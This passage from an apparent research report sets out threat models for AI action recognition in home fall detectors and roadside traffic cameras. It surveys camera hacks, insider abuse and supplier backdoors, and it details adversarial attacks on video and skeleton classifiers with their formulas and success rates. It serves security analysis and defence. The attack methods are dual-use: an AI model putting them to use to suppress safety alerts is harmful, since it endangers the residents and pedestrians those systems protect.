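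In the largest recent case, South Korean police announced four arrests in November 2025 over the hacking of about 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses, according to Financial News' *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (2025). The cameras had simple passwords, such as repeated characters. Police do not believe the four worked together. The counts for each suspect add up to about 148,000, perhaps because more than one suspect hacked some of the same cameras. Two of the suspects sold edited footage as sexual material for virtual assets worth about 53 million won in total.

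People who sell footage need a working camera and an unsuspecting owner, so they gain nothing by making the system miss a fall. A harasser might enjoy setting off a false fall alarm that makes relatives rush over, but the intruders in the Ring case could already frighten people by talking to them. The more serious possibility is a remote criminal who works with a burglar. The criminal can watch the live video until the family leaves and then, if the account allows it, turn off the alerts.

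Large numbers of cameras have been hijacked, but a password usually only lets an intruder watch the video and change settings. To add a perturbation, the attacker must also be able to alter the live video before the model analyses it, as Li and colleagues assumed their attacker could. An attacker with that access could instead replace the video with an earlier recording of the empty room, without knowing anything about the model.

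### A compromised vendor or model supplier

Someone inside a vendor, or someone who has broken into its systems, could reach every home that uses the product. They may know the model completely, control its updates and have access to customers' recordings. A product may also depend on a model that another company runs, as the Junca and Junca prototype depends on Google's Gemini. In that case, insiders at the other company could be attackers too.

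According to the FTC, one Ring employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in intimate spaces such as bedrooms and bathrooms over several months, and stopped only after a colleague discovered it. Ring couldn't establish how many other employees had done something similar because it had not monitored their access to videos. The case shows how much one insider could see, but it is not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a home product, because the employee did not interfere with detection.

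A backdoor would let an insider make a fall detector fail only where somebody had placed the trigger. If the insider made the detector worse for everybody, complaints and a drop in alerts might expose the sabotage. But the trigger might be placed months or years later, and the backdoor would have to survive every update until then. The attack makes sense only against a carefully chosen victim, and an insider could probably get the same result by switching off that customer's alerts on the company's server.

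Insiders can also do damage with the ordinary controls. Raising the score needed for an alert, or adding a cautious sentence like the one in the Junca and Junca prototype's instruction, would suppress real alarms but look like a reasonable attempt to reduce false ones.

### How the five compare

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge and access | Timing | Need for concealment | Cheapest way to the same end |
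|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder outside | Suppress an alert; possibly trigger a door release | How the cameras connect; no inside access | Chooses the moment | Low, and only until they leave | Come when nobody is home; jam the Wi-Fi |
| Person with legitimate access | Suppress a fall alert, cause false ones or send commands to devices | The room, the app or the account; no technical knowledge | Any time, often over months | Varies; high for a carer who expects an inspection | Ignore or close the alert; stay in the room |
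| Person who gains from a missed fall | A fall with no alert, or with no record | Presence in the home, or control of its records | Planned for a staged fall; unpredictable for a real one | Very high, since investigators may examine the log | Repeat a staged fall until the system misses one; omit a real fall from the report |
| Remote criminal | Footage, ransom or harassment; sometimes suppressed alerts | A password; for a perturbation, control of the video stream | Can watch and wait | High for secret viewing; none for harassment | Log in and change the settings |
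| Compromised supplier | Suppress or cause alerts in many homes, or in one chosen home | Full access to the model and its updates | Long in advance for a backdoor | High, through testing and later updates | Change a threshold or switch off one customer's alerts |

Published research offers limited evidence of how common each of these attackers is. Brown, Tuptuk and colleagues (2025) reviewed 543 papers in *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices*, and 253 of them focused on attacks. They classed 112 of those 253 as laboratory experiments, 71 as speculation by experts and only 5 as real-world evidence. These counts of papers don't measure how often the crimes happen. Where a database allowed it, the researchers excluded papers that mentioned health or patients, so they probably missed work on fall detectors.

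Somebody may have used a perturbation in a home without anyone noticing. A successful attack on a fall detector would look like an ordinary missed fall, and investigators might not think to check the device's log. But few home products recognise actions, and each of the five attackers has something easier to try first, so such attacks are more likely to be very rare than common and well hidden.

### The resident who does not want to be monitored

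All five threat models assume that the system protects the person it watches, but it endangers some residents. Pickering's *When technology hurts* draws on Refuge's interviews with 15 physically disabled women who had used its technology abuse service. One of them, Kate, lived with cameras in every room and listening devices that she had neither wanted nor set up. She had no access to the apps. When she objected, her partner told her that the cameras were there for her benefit. A threat model written from his point of view would list Kate as an attacker trying to suppress detection, even though evading the cameras could have made her safer.

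Visitors and employees may be in a similar position. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) presents a threat model of AI-driven home devices as perceived by domestic workers in the UK, who work under other people's cameras.

Dementia care is a harder case because the monitoring may do real good. In *Unpaid carers of people with dementia and information communication technology*, carers describe watching a spouse or relative through ordinary cameras and baby monitors. One carer, who had put cameras in the lounge and conservatory, said they brought peace of mind. But the person on camera may be glad to stay at home for longer, may hate being watched, or may feel differently from one day to the next. If they throw a towel over the camera and then fall, no one will see the fall and come to help.

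A resident can easily evade a camera by covering the lens, unplugging it or staying in a room without one. Wi-Fi sensing is harder to escape because it has no lens to cover, and someone without access to the account may not know that it is on. Concealment matters most to residents like Kate, whose partner might punish an obvious attempt to avoid monitoring. Designers could make a detector send a warning whenever somebody covers it, which would expose a neglectful carer but also alert an abusive partner that the resident had tried to get some privacy.

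A more robust model doesn't solve this problem, because it can't distinguish a resident who is evading it from someone who wants to harm them. A model that is easy to fool would protect Kate poorly, since she would need technical skill to fool it, and it would leave other residents exposed to anyone else who wanted to do so. Kate had no say in whether the cameras went up and no access of her own to the account that controlled them.

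## Who would attack traffic surveillance, and what could they reach?

Anyone can walk or drive into a traffic camera's view, whereas interfering with a home system, such as a fall detector in a bedroom, usually requires having a key, knowing a password or belonging to the family. But most people with a reason to interfere with traffic cameras can get what they want without fooling a recognition model.

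### What changes on a road

Roadside cameras are often mounted high up and far from the people they record. Suppose an image has 1,080 rows of pixels and covers 35 degrees from top to bottom. A person 1.7 metres tall takes up about 146 rows at a distance of 20 metres, but only 29 at 100 metres. Shrinking the whole frame to the 112 rows that C3D uses would leave the distant person 3 rows tall, so a practical system has to crop the area around each person first. At 100 metres, a pattern on a jacket loses most of its detail, which hinders an attacker in the scene but not one who can alter the video stream.

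People also pass one camera after another. Flock, a US maker of roadside cameras, left some of its live streams open to the internet, and reporters from 404 Media used them to watch a man rollerblading along a path in Brookhaven, Georgia. One camera zoomed in and tracked him, and minutes later he appeared on another. To stay undetected, he would have had to fool both cameras, probably from different angles, whereas someone who wants to cause a false alert has to fool only one.

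A few operators handle alerts from many cameras, so a false alert at a quiet junction can delay the response to a real one elsewhere. Some outputs also change traffic signals or start the process of issuing a fine.

### A driver avoiding a penalty

A driver wants the camera to miss the phone in their hand, their unfastened belt or their number plate. They control only their own car. They may know where the cameras are, but they can't see what the software reports, and their only feedback is whether a fine arrives later. That rules out query-based attacks, so the driver would have to rely on a perturbation made using another model and keep it on the car for every journey, where any police officer could notice it. Holding the phone out of view or letting the plate get dirty requires no knowledge of the model.

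Published attacks of this kind mostly involve the car and its plate. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes patterns on a vehicle's body meant to make it undetectable, while Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, use the rim around the plate. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, a security professional and a media company drove a patterned Toyota Yaris past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," the security professional said, according to TechSpot, though the video of the test had not yet appeared. The test targeted a real recognition model, but that model detects vehicles, not actions. The camera also kept recording, so anyone who watched the footage would still see the car.

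A misread plate can hurt innocent people. *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), by the US public-interest law firm Institute for Justice, describes how a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's plate. Police then detained an innocent couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the car. Nobody had attacked the camera, but a driver who made their plate read as another person's could cause the same kind of stop if officers acted before comparing the photograph with the car in front of them.

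### A person hiding an act

Someone breaking into a parked car wants to avoid triggering an alert at the time or appearing in a search later. Searches matter more than they used to. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that US police departments have used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people by description, including "person on skateboard". Such a search depends partly on what the person is doing, so an attack on action recognition might affect the results.

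This attacker chooses the place and the moment, needs access only to the street, and probably knows no more about the model than the driver does. But fooling the model doesn't remove the footage. If the car's owner reports a break-in at around nine, an officer can watch the recording from that time. The attack would work best for acts that nobody reports. Wearing a hood or choosing a street without a camera is much simpler than fooling the model.

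Some people have good reason to hide from roadside cameras. Iran's cameras are believed to help the authorities identify and pursue protesters, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*. As in Kate's home, a more robust model would help whoever controls the cameras.

### Someone causing false incidents

An attacker might want to slow traffic or keep operators busy. The easiest way is to cause a real incident, for example by stopping a car in a live lane, or to phone in a hoax. Fooling the software is also possible in principle. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* reports that one designer has sold clothes printed with number plates so that plate readers record cars that aren't there.

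The most detailed research on false inputs to traffic signals does not involve cameras at all. Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading by radio, and a signal system called I-SIG uses these messages to divide up the green time at a junction. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, simulated an attacker who has hacked the transmitter in their own car but doesn't know how I-SIG works. The attacker first records the broadcasts and the resulting signal timings, and trains a substitute model to predict one from the other. Then they look for the false vehicles that would change the prediction most:

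$$\max_{X_a} \; \|f(X_o) - f(X_a)\|_2$$

Here f is the substitute model, X_o describes the traffic as observed, X_a describes it with false vehicles added, and the double bars measure the difference between the two predicted timing plans. The formula closely resembles the one for perturbing a video clip, except that a false vehicle has to be plausible rather than faint. It can make a queue longer, for example, but can't remove a real car from it.

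Adding one false vehicle each time I-SIG recalculated the signals raised total delay by 19% over five simulated hours. Adding up to ten each time raised it by 23%, or about 9 seconds for a driver who would normally wait 40. The attacker maximised the change in signal timings, not the delay, so an attack aimed at delay might do more damage. But the test covered only one simulated junction, where separate hardware kept every green between 5 and 30 seconds and prevented conflicting directions from getting a green together.

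*Evaluating Cybersecurity Risks of Cooperative Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic Environments* (2021) proposes a similar attack for motorway slip roads. The attacker alters a moving car's messages so that it appears to have stopped. This should cause congestion but pass simple checks, such as whether a car has jumped from one place to another. Neither attack involves a recognition model or matters where signals rely only on buried loops or cameras.

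### An intruder in the network

In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) broke into a live traffic signal network in Michigan with the road agency's cooperation. The radio links were unencrypted and the devices still had their default passwords. From a single point on the network, the researchers could send commands to any junction, and they changed the lights at a real one. The junction cameras were on the same network, but the researchers did not try to fool any recognition software. They had no hardware for testing attacks on cameras or sensors, and they did not need such attacks to control the lights.

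A separate malfunction unit at each junction prevented the worst outcome, conflicting green lights. If the controller tries to show them, the unit overrides it and switches the lights to a safe pattern, such as flashing red, until somebody visits the junction to reset it. Ghena and colleagues point out that an intruder could trigger this safe mode on purpose at one junction after another, faster than technicians could reset them.

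That study is from 2014, and other networks may be better protected. But signal controllers have had serious flaws since then. SK-CERT's *SWARCO TRAFFIC SYSTEMS CPU LS4000 zraniteľnosť* (2020), a Slovak government warning, gave the maximum severity score of 10.0 to a flaw that let a remote attacker run code on a traffic-light controller without logging in. The manufacturer had issued a fix.

Real intruders have mostly wanted money or information. *Romanian Woman Pleads Guilty to Federal Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, 2018) reports that ransomware disabled two-thirds of the Washington police's outdoor cameras in January 2017, days before the presidential inauguration. It locked 126 computers, and the full ransom would have been about $60,800. The criminals did not try to change what any software recognised.

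Spies, like the people who sell footage from home cameras, have no reason to make a recognition model fail. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Israel had access to Tehran's traffic cameras for years before the 2026 air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Calcalist's *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei* relays that one camera angle showed where bodyguards and drivers parked and whom they escorted. Security Management reports that more than 20 agencies warned in 2025 of a Russian state campaign to break into cameras at logistics and technology companies. In *Эксперты рассказали об атаках на дорожные камеры в РФ*, an article in the Russian motoring magazine Za Rulem, a security consultant said that criminals still sell a service that follows individuals through road and city cameras,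 though few people are worth following.

Cybernews' *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting China-made Dahua cameras* reports that, according to Ukraine's computer emergency team, intruders changed device settings and created their own accounts as well as accessing video streams. It is unclear how many cameras they compromised. As with a hijacked home account, access to the settings may be enough to turn off an alert.

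In June 2017, a contractor accidentally introduced the WannaCry ransomware into the speed and red-light camera network in the Australian state of Victoria, as iTnews' *WannaCry didn't compromise Vic speed cameras* explains. The malware spread to 43 camera control units and 67 site controllers, according to the Road Safety Camera Commissioner's *Interim Report on Viral Infection* (2017). It encrypted nothing, and the infected machines showed no obvious symptoms. A camera supplier started investigating only because other, uninfected machines kept crashing.

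Police responded by cancelling 590 fines, iTnews reported in *Vic Police cancels 590 road fines after WannaCry infection*. The commissioner then found no evidence that the malware had affected any fine, and saw no reason to keep withholding them. Separate devices measured the speeds, and two assessors had to check each possible offence independently. The final investigation, summarised in the Road Safety Camera Commissioner's *WannaCry malicious ransomware* (2018), also found the system accurate and reliable throughout. So the malware did not alter any recognition or speed results, but doubt about the equipment was enough to spare drivers their fines for a while.

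### Suppliers and insiders

An insider has little need to alter a recognition model, as two Los Angeles traffic engineers showed by sending commands to the signals without involving one. Prosecutors alleged that they used a supervisor's credentials to reprogram signal control boxes at four critical junctions before a union protest in August 2006, and locked their colleagues out, according to The Register (2007). They later pleaded guilty to illegally accessing a city computer and admitted disconnecting four boxes. Olivarez-Giles (2008) reports in *Traffic engineers admit hacking* that the signals took four days to become fully operational again and that no accidents were reported.

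A supplier could do the same thing more quietly and in more places. In August 2026 Slovakia's National Security Authority, NBÚ, published a warning about speed cameras after examining a borrowed NERO R-ONE. NBÚ's *Varovanie* (2026) lists remote access that the user could not fully control, and a mismatch between the declared measurement software and the software the camera used. Soitron (2026), which had sold two cameras to the Interior Ministry, removed them and refunded the money. NBÚ does not claim that anybody changed a measurement, and Paganini (2026), in *Slovakia Warns of Cyber Risks in Road Speed Cameras*, emphasises exposed vehicle data and remote access more than deleted speeding tickets. These cameras measure speed rather than recognise actions, but a buyer who can't tell which software produces a speed reading also couldn't tell whether a recognition model was the version that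 passed its tests or a later one with a backdoor.

If the model had a backdoor, a sticker on a particular car could stop cameras from reporting its driver. An insider would more likely delete the record, or add the car to a list of exempt vehicles if the authority keeps one. The main advantage of altering the model instead is avoiding changes that an audit might reveal.

Outsiders may be able to learn some of what a supplier knows by stealing a camera. *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, September 2026) reported on hackers who had breached a stolen device. A former Secret Service cybercrime expert said the incident did not appear to have compromised Flock's broader cloud network. But if a camera stores its own recognition model, a thief who copies the model could prepare a white-box attack on every camera that runs the same version.

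| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge and access | Timing | Need for concealment | Cheapest way to the same end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoiding a penalty | A missed offence or an unreadable plate | Own car; perhaps camera locations; no view of the output | Every journey | Moderate, since police may notice an altered car | Keep the phone out of view; obscure the plate |
| Person hiding an act | No alert and no search result | The street; perhaps camera locations | Chooses the moment, but must pass every camera on the route | High, from passers-by and from anyone who watches the footage | Wear a hood; go where there is no camera |
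| Person causing false incidents | Congestion, or operators too busy for real incidents | A public road, or a transmitter whose messages the signals use | Chooses the moment; may have to repeat the attack | Low for one incident, high for a long campaign | Stop a car in a lane; make hoax calls |
| Network intruder | Information, ransom or control of signals; possibly hidden or invented events | Video, settings or controllers; the model only if it is within reach | Can wait for years | High for spying, none for ransom | Watch the video; switch cameras off; command the signals |
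| Supplier or insider | Hide or invent events across a network, or for one chosen car | The model and its updates, or an authorised account | Long in advance for a backdoor; at once for a command | High, through tests and audits | Delete a record; change a threshold; reprogram the signals |

### When a crossing loses a pedestrian

An older man walking at 0.7 metres per second would need about 17 seconds to cross a 12-metre road. A signal controller might guarantee pedestrians 10 seconds, which is enough at 1.2 metres per second, and add more for as long as a camera detects someone on the road. If an attacker suppressed the detection, the controller would start changing the lights for traffic after 10 seconds, when the man had walked only 7 metres. He would still be 5 metres from the kerb, or slightly closer, when the cars got their green, and his safety would depend on drivers noticing him.

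A fallback timer that takes over when the camera fails would not help the man, because the camera would report an empty road and the controller would detect no fault. This gives a perturbation a rare advantage over paint on the lens, which might trigger a fault and start the timer. To protect him, the timer has to apply on every cycle. If the controller always guaranteed 17 seconds, he would reach the kerb whatever the camera reported, but traffic would be stopped for up to seven extra seconds when people cross faster.

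Even that timer does not stop an intruder in the network. Ghena and colleagues found that the controllers they studied let a user change the minimum and maximum times remotely. The malfunction unit might not intervene, because it blocks conflicting greens and yellow or red lights that are too short, but allows short greens.

A second sensor, such as radar, protects against the attack if either sensor can hold the traffic on its own. If the attack makes the camera miss 80% of pedestrians, the radar misses its usual 5%, and the errors are independent, the crossing misses 4% of pedestrians. If the controller held the traffic only when both sensors detected a pedestrian, it would miss 81%, slightly more than with the camera alone. Victoria requires two devices to agree before a speeding case can go ahead, which is sensible there because it protects drivers from wrongful fines.

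A human operator would be too slow to save the man, because they would have only a few seconds to notice him, realize the lights were about to change, and hold them. Engineers who later review near misses might discover that the lights keep changing before people finish crossing, which could protect later pedestrians.

### When false alerts fill a control room

Suppose an attacker makes an incident detection system report stopped cars at a dozen places along a motorway. An operator opens the first camera, sees traffic moving normally, dismisses the alert and goes on to the next. Meanwhile, a car breaks down in a live lane. Its alert is queued behind the false ones, so the operator doesn't reach it in time to close the lane, and another driver hits the car. If software sets warning signs or speed limits automatically, the false alerts may slow traffic before an operator has checked any of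 them. After dismissing many false alerts, operators may also lower the system's sensitivity, so that it misses real incidents after the attack has ended.

A timer can limit traffic disruption by cancelling an automatic speed limit after a few minutes unless new data or an operator confirms it. The timer should not also close unread alerts, because it would discard alerts about real breakdowns along with false ones.

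A second sensor is most useful for deciding which alerts to check first. If radar and camera both report a stopped car, operators can check that alert before those supported by only one sensor. Automatic signs could require both sensors to agree. But discarding every alert that lacks support from both would let an attacker hide a real breakdown by fooling just one.

The human reviewer can usually dismiss a false alert after one look at the video, but a burst of alerts uses up the time needed to look. Grouping alerts by camera would help if the attacker has reached only one or two cameras, because twenty stopped-car alerts from one camera would take up one place in the queue instead of twenty. It would help less against an intruder who can send alerts from every camera on the route. Neither review nor grouping helps against someone who leaves a real car in the lane, because that alert is correct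 and the operators have to deal with it.

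## Can an attacker who reaches the video stream or pose data change the result?

In laboratory tests, an attacker who knows the recognition model and can alter its input after the sensor has recorded it can usually cause a wrong result. An attacker who doesn't know the model succeeds between 3% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, the attack method and the test setup. But someone with this kind of access can often freeze the picture or play back an old recording instead, so a perturbation is only worth the effort if it achieves something those simpler methods can't.

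### Hiding one action in live video

Li and colleagues first described their attack on live video in 2018. In 2019, Li, Neupane and colleagues reported the full experiments in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*. They tried to make C3D miss one chosen kind of action while still recognising all the others.

Even a white-box attacker with access to the stream can't predict what the person will do or where each clip will start and end, and computing a new perturbation for every clip as it arrives would take a lot of processing. So the researchers prepared a single 16-frame perturbation in advance and repeated it over the whole stream, changing no colour value by more than 10 on the scale of 0 to 255.

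An ordinary universal perturbation hid the target action, but it caused so many other errors that someone would presumably investigate. When the action to hide was "applying lipstick", C3D misclassified 84% of the lipstick clips. It also recognised only 45% of the other clips, labelling archery as "swing" and a crawling baby as "cutting in kitchen". A camera that classifies consecutive clips at 30 frames per second processes 6,750 clips an hour, so at that error rate it would produce about 3,700 wrong labels an hour.

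Li and colleagues therefore trained a second network to produce a perturbation with two aims:

$$\min_{p}\;\sum_{o=0}^{15}\Big[\lambda\sum_{x\in T}-\log\big(1-Q(x+p_o)\big)+\sum_{x\in S}-\log Q(x+p_o)\Big]$$

Here p is the perturbation and Q is the score that C3D gives to the correct label. T contains training clips of the action to hide, and S contains clips of other actions. The first inner sum is small when C3D gives the hidden action a low score, the second is small when it gives the other actions high scores, and λ balances the two. The attacker doesn't know where each clip starts, so p has to work at all 16 possible starting points. The outer sum covers them using p_o, which is p shifted by o frames, with the frames that drop off one end moved to the other.

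Without the outer sum, the attack was sensitive to the starting point. On one lipstick clip, it worked at only 4 of the 16 starting points, all within two frames of the expected one. The table averages results over all starting points for one action from UCF-101 (YouTube videos of 101 human actions) and two from Jester (videos of 27 hand gestures).

| Action to hide | Misread without an attack | Misread, perturbation built for one starting point | Misread, perturbation built for all 16 |
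|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | 4.5% | 68.3% | 84.0% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 12.9% | 52.4% | 85.1% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | 6.3% | 57.8% | 79.0% |

The "misread" figures include clips that C3D would have got wrong anyway, so the attack itself deserves slightly less credit than they suggest.

With the lipstick perturbation running, C3D still recognised 87.5% of other clips, compared with 91.8% when nobody was attacking it. At 6,750 clips an hour, that adds about 290 wrong labels to the 550 or so that the model produces unaided, which an operator could easily put down to a bad day. Gestures were harder. With the perturbation for "sliding hand right", the model's accuracy on other gestures fell from 90.4% to 81.0%. Li and colleagues also tried adding one identical image to every frame. For "shaking hand", this hid 71% of the target clips but left only 55% of other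 gestures correctly recognised. (They suggest that someone could put such an image on a transparent film over the lens.)

These results are good evidence that unknown clip boundaries don't protect a video model, but weaker evidence that the attack would work on a fall alarm. C3D is an old model, the hidden actions were applying lipstick and making hand gestures, and the researchers counted clips, not whole events. They also added the perturbation directly to the frames that C3D received. On a real network, the attacker would usually have to decompress the video, add the perturbation and compress it again without causing a noticeable delay, and the compression might remove part of the perturbation. The attack also doesn't carry over directly to something like the Junca and Junca prototype, because outsiders can't inspect Gemini. Li and colleagues thought black-box attacks would be feasible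 too, but left them for later work.

### Changing a skeleton without anyone noticing

An attacker who alters pose data can change far fewer values than one who alters video. A skeleton sequence of 25 joints in three dimensions over 60 frames has 4,500 values, while a C3D clip has 602,112. By the rough estimate used earlier, a chosen perturbation is therefore about 67 times as strong as random noise of the same size for the skeleton sequence, and about 776 times as strong for the clip.

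Each change is also easier to see. If an attacker moves a wrist by 2 centimetres in a single frame of a 30-frame-per-second recording, the wrist twitches on screen. The forearm may briefly change length, and the wrist appears to accelerate at up to 36 metres per second squared, nearly four times the acceleration of gravity. Spreading the change over several joints in the same frame does little to hide it, because the whole body then twitches.

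Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, designed an attack called SMART to avoid this. It looks for an altered motion that minimises a combined loss:

$$L = w\,L_c+(1-w)\,L_p,\qquad L_p=\alpha\,l_{dyn}+(1-\alpha)\,l_{bl}$$

The classification loss L_c falls as the model moves away from the correct label, or towards a particular wrong label if the attacker wants one. The perceptual loss L_p rises as the motion starts to look wrong. One part of it, l_bl, measures changes in bone length in every frame. The other compares the altered motion q̂ with the original q:

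$$l_{dyn}=\beta_0\|q-\hat q\|^2+\beta_2\|\ddot q-\ddot{\hat q}\|^2$$

The first term penalises moving the joints, and the second penalises changing their acceleration, which the double dots denote. The weights w, α and β set how much each part matters. Matching the original acceleration avoids twitching and preserves a jump, whereas smoothing the motion would avoid twitching but flatten the jump.

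With full knowledge of the model, SMART produced a wrong label in 97% to 99% of cases on average across five models, depending on the dataset. When it had to produce a specific wrong label chosen at random, the averages were 72% to 90%. Random targets make the test demanding because some are very different from the real action. For example, making "running" look like "squat" is much harder than making "clapping over the head" look like "raising two hands".

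Wang and colleagues recruited 41 people for their viewing tests. When viewers saw an altered motion and had to choose between the original label and the model's wrong label, they chose the original 93% of the time. When they saw the altered and original motions side by side, they missed the changes in about 82% of trials. In a separate comparison, that figure was only 42% for motions built to fool one older model. SMART generally moved joints further than a version that only limited the size of the movement, yet viewers found SMART's motions more natural. A small ε is therefore a poor guide to whether a person would notice a change to a skeleton.

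In most homes, though, nobody watches the pose data live. Making the altered poses realistic would instead help an attacker get past software that checks for impossible bone lengths, or past an investigator who replays the pose data after a fall because the system kept no video.

### Attacking a pose model from outside

Wang and colleagues also tested whether motions altered to fool one model transfer to others. Motions altered to fool 2s-AGCN also fooled three other models about 98% of the time, but fooled a fourth, MS-G3D, only 3% of the time. Between another pair of models, the rates were 7% in one direction and 11% in the other. An attacker who can't test the target therefore can't predict how often the altered motions will fool it.

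The high figures were lower in a stricter comparison. Diao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TASAR*, ran several attacks under one common limit on how far any coordinate could move. SMART's transfer rate averaged 12%, while their own attack, TASAR, averaged 35.5%. On NTU60, a public set of about 57,000 recordings of 60 actions, TASAR's success rate varied from 16% to 67% depending on the pair of models.

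Diao and colleagues suspect that attacks transfer poorly because a skeleton model's loss is unusually sensitive to small changes in the model's internal values. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one model may therefore fail on another. TASAR attaches small extra layers to the attacker's substitute model, varies them at random, and searches for a perturbation that works on average across the variants. It also accounts for how a joint's position in one frame affects where it should be in the next. The results fit the explanation, but they come from a handful of models.

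When TASAR had to produce a particular wrong label, its average transfer rate stayed below 10% for every substitute model tested. An outsider relying on transfer would therefore find it much easier to suppress a fall alarm than to trigger a false one, because a false alarm requires the specific label "fall", while almost any other label would hide a real fall.

An attacker who can query the model has a much better chance of changing the result. BASAR (Diao and colleagues, 2021) sends altered motions to the target model and receives only the top label for each. It uses those labels to search for a small change that crosses the boundary between the right label and a wrong one, repeatedly pulling the motion back towards natural human movement. *Bones of Contention* (Cao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents ISAAC-K, an attack that needs fewer queries. ISAAC-K uses a publicly available model to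 find the joints that matter most for the label, then perturbs only those joints, trying different directions and correcting bone lengths and abrupt changes between frames.

On the three-dimensional recordings in NTU60, ISAAC-K fooled the models on 88% to 100% of motions, depending on the model, with an average of 20 to 75 queries. BASAR succeeded on 60% to 97%, with an average of 49 to 172 queries. The averages count only successful attacks, and Cao and colleagues had to modify BASAR for the comparison, which made its motions look less natural. They also let ISAAC-K move coordinates up to 40 times as far as Diao and colleagues allowed, if both teams scaled their data in the same way. When ISAAC-K had to produce a chosen label, its success rate fell to 19% to 31%. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, only slightly reduced its success rate when any wrong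 label counted.

In viewing tests, 92.5% of people chose the original label for motions altered by ISAAC-K. When shown an original and an altered motion together, only 32% correctly picked the real one. People who can't tell the difference should be right about half the time, so this result may mean that many viewers did see a difference and thought the altered version looked more real. Cao and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign that viewers couldn't tell the two apart.

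A variant called ISAAC-N needs no queries. It replaces the lower body in the recording with one that is sitting, crouching or kneeling, and leaves the upper body unchanged. This caused six models to mislabel between 5% and 37% of actions. Cao and colleagues suggest that a person under surveillance could do the same by changing posture, although they tested the attack by editing recordings. It suits actions people do with their arms, such as drinking, better than falls, which also involve the legs. It also looks like an ordinary weakness in the models, since people may drink while kneeling without trying to evade recognition.

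The highest success rate for an attack built without querying the target model comes from Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*. They trained a diffusion model, a kind of generative model, on natural movement. Their attack uses it to shift a motion towards a different label while keeping it close to movements people really make. In their black-box test, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average, compared with 46% for TASAR and 42% for SMART. They used the target model only at the end, to check whether the attack had worked.

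There are two reasons to be careful with the 97%. First, the test used 100STYLE, whose labels describe 100 styles of movement, not different actions, and the diffusion model had learned from the same dataset. An outsider couldn't train on a manufacturer's private recordings in the same way. Second, and more basically, Chang and colleagues asked viewers which motions looked attacked, but not which style they showed. If the attack turned one style into a convincing example of another, the model's new label was correct. Wang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both checked for this with viewers.

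| Attack | Queries to the target | Success with any wrong label | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, transferred | None | 3% to 98%, depending on the models | Wang and colleagues |
| SMART, transferred | None | 12% on average | Diao and colleagues |
| SMART, transferred | None | 42% on average, on movement styles | Chang and colleagues |
| TASAR | None | 35.5% on average | Diao and colleagues |
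| TASAR | None | 46% on average, on movement styles | Chang and colleagues |
| BASAR, modified | 49 to 172 | 60% to 97% | Cao and colleagues |
| ISAAC-K | 20 to 75 | 88% to 100% | Cao and colleagues |
| ISAAC-N, lower body replaced | None | 5% to 37% | Cao and colleagues |
| Diffusion-based attack | None during the attack | 97% on average, on movement styles | Chang and colleagues |

The attack is essentially the same in SMART's three rows, but its success depends on the dataset, the models and how far it is allowed to move the joints.

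Even an attack that needs only twenty to seventy-five queries is awkward to carry out in a real home. The attacker can't practise on the resident's own alarm, because the first query classified as "fall" would set it off. They need separate access to the same model, perhaps through a second account or an identical device. SMART, TASAR, ISAAC-K and the diffusion-based attack all start from a particular motion, so the attacker has to wait until the resident falls, hold back the pose data, work out the changes and then send the altered version on. Chang and colleagues' attack takes 1.7 seconds per motion on average, and thirty queries at one per second would take half a minute. A delay of that length might go unnoticed. But the attacker needs a working fall detector to know which motion to hold back, and with one they could delete the fall from the data instead of altering it.

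### Freezing, replaying or cutting the stream

Li and colleagues consider this objection and argue that frozen frames or old recordings would not be stealthy enough. Their example is a care home with several cameras. The attacker doesn't know when or where a resident will fall, so would have to replace the video from every camera for long periods, ideally all the time. The recordings would need to match the current weather and the people present, and no resident could appear in two rooms at once.

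This is a fair argument against replay in a building where staff watch the screens. It is much weaker for a private home with one camera, one resident and nobody watching, where a recording of the same person in the same armchair might be enough for the attack to work.

A perturbation is also less useful to an attacker in the staffed building, because it is designed to leave the picture looking unchanged. Li and colleagues are right that an operator wouldn't notice anything odd about the image, but anyone watching the screen would still see the resident fall. Replaying earlier footage can hide the fall from both people and the model.

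| Method | Knowledge of the model | Hides the event from a viewer | Other alerts keep working | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the stream | None | Yes | No | A lost connection |
| Freezing it | None | Yes | No | Identical frames; a clock that stops |
| Replaying old data | None | Yes, if the recording fits | No | Repeated footage; the wrong people, light or weather |
| Adding a perturbation | A great deal, or a lucky transfer | No | Mostly | Falls on video with no alert |

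Li and colleagues also mention an attacker who delays the video briefly and perturbs only the clips that matter. The same delay would let a replay attacker splice in a few seconds of the resident sitting down. Either way, hiding the fall may not be enough, because the resident is still on the floor afterwards. If the system also recognises someone lying there, the first attacker has to suppress that label too, and the replay attacker has to replay footage for much longer.

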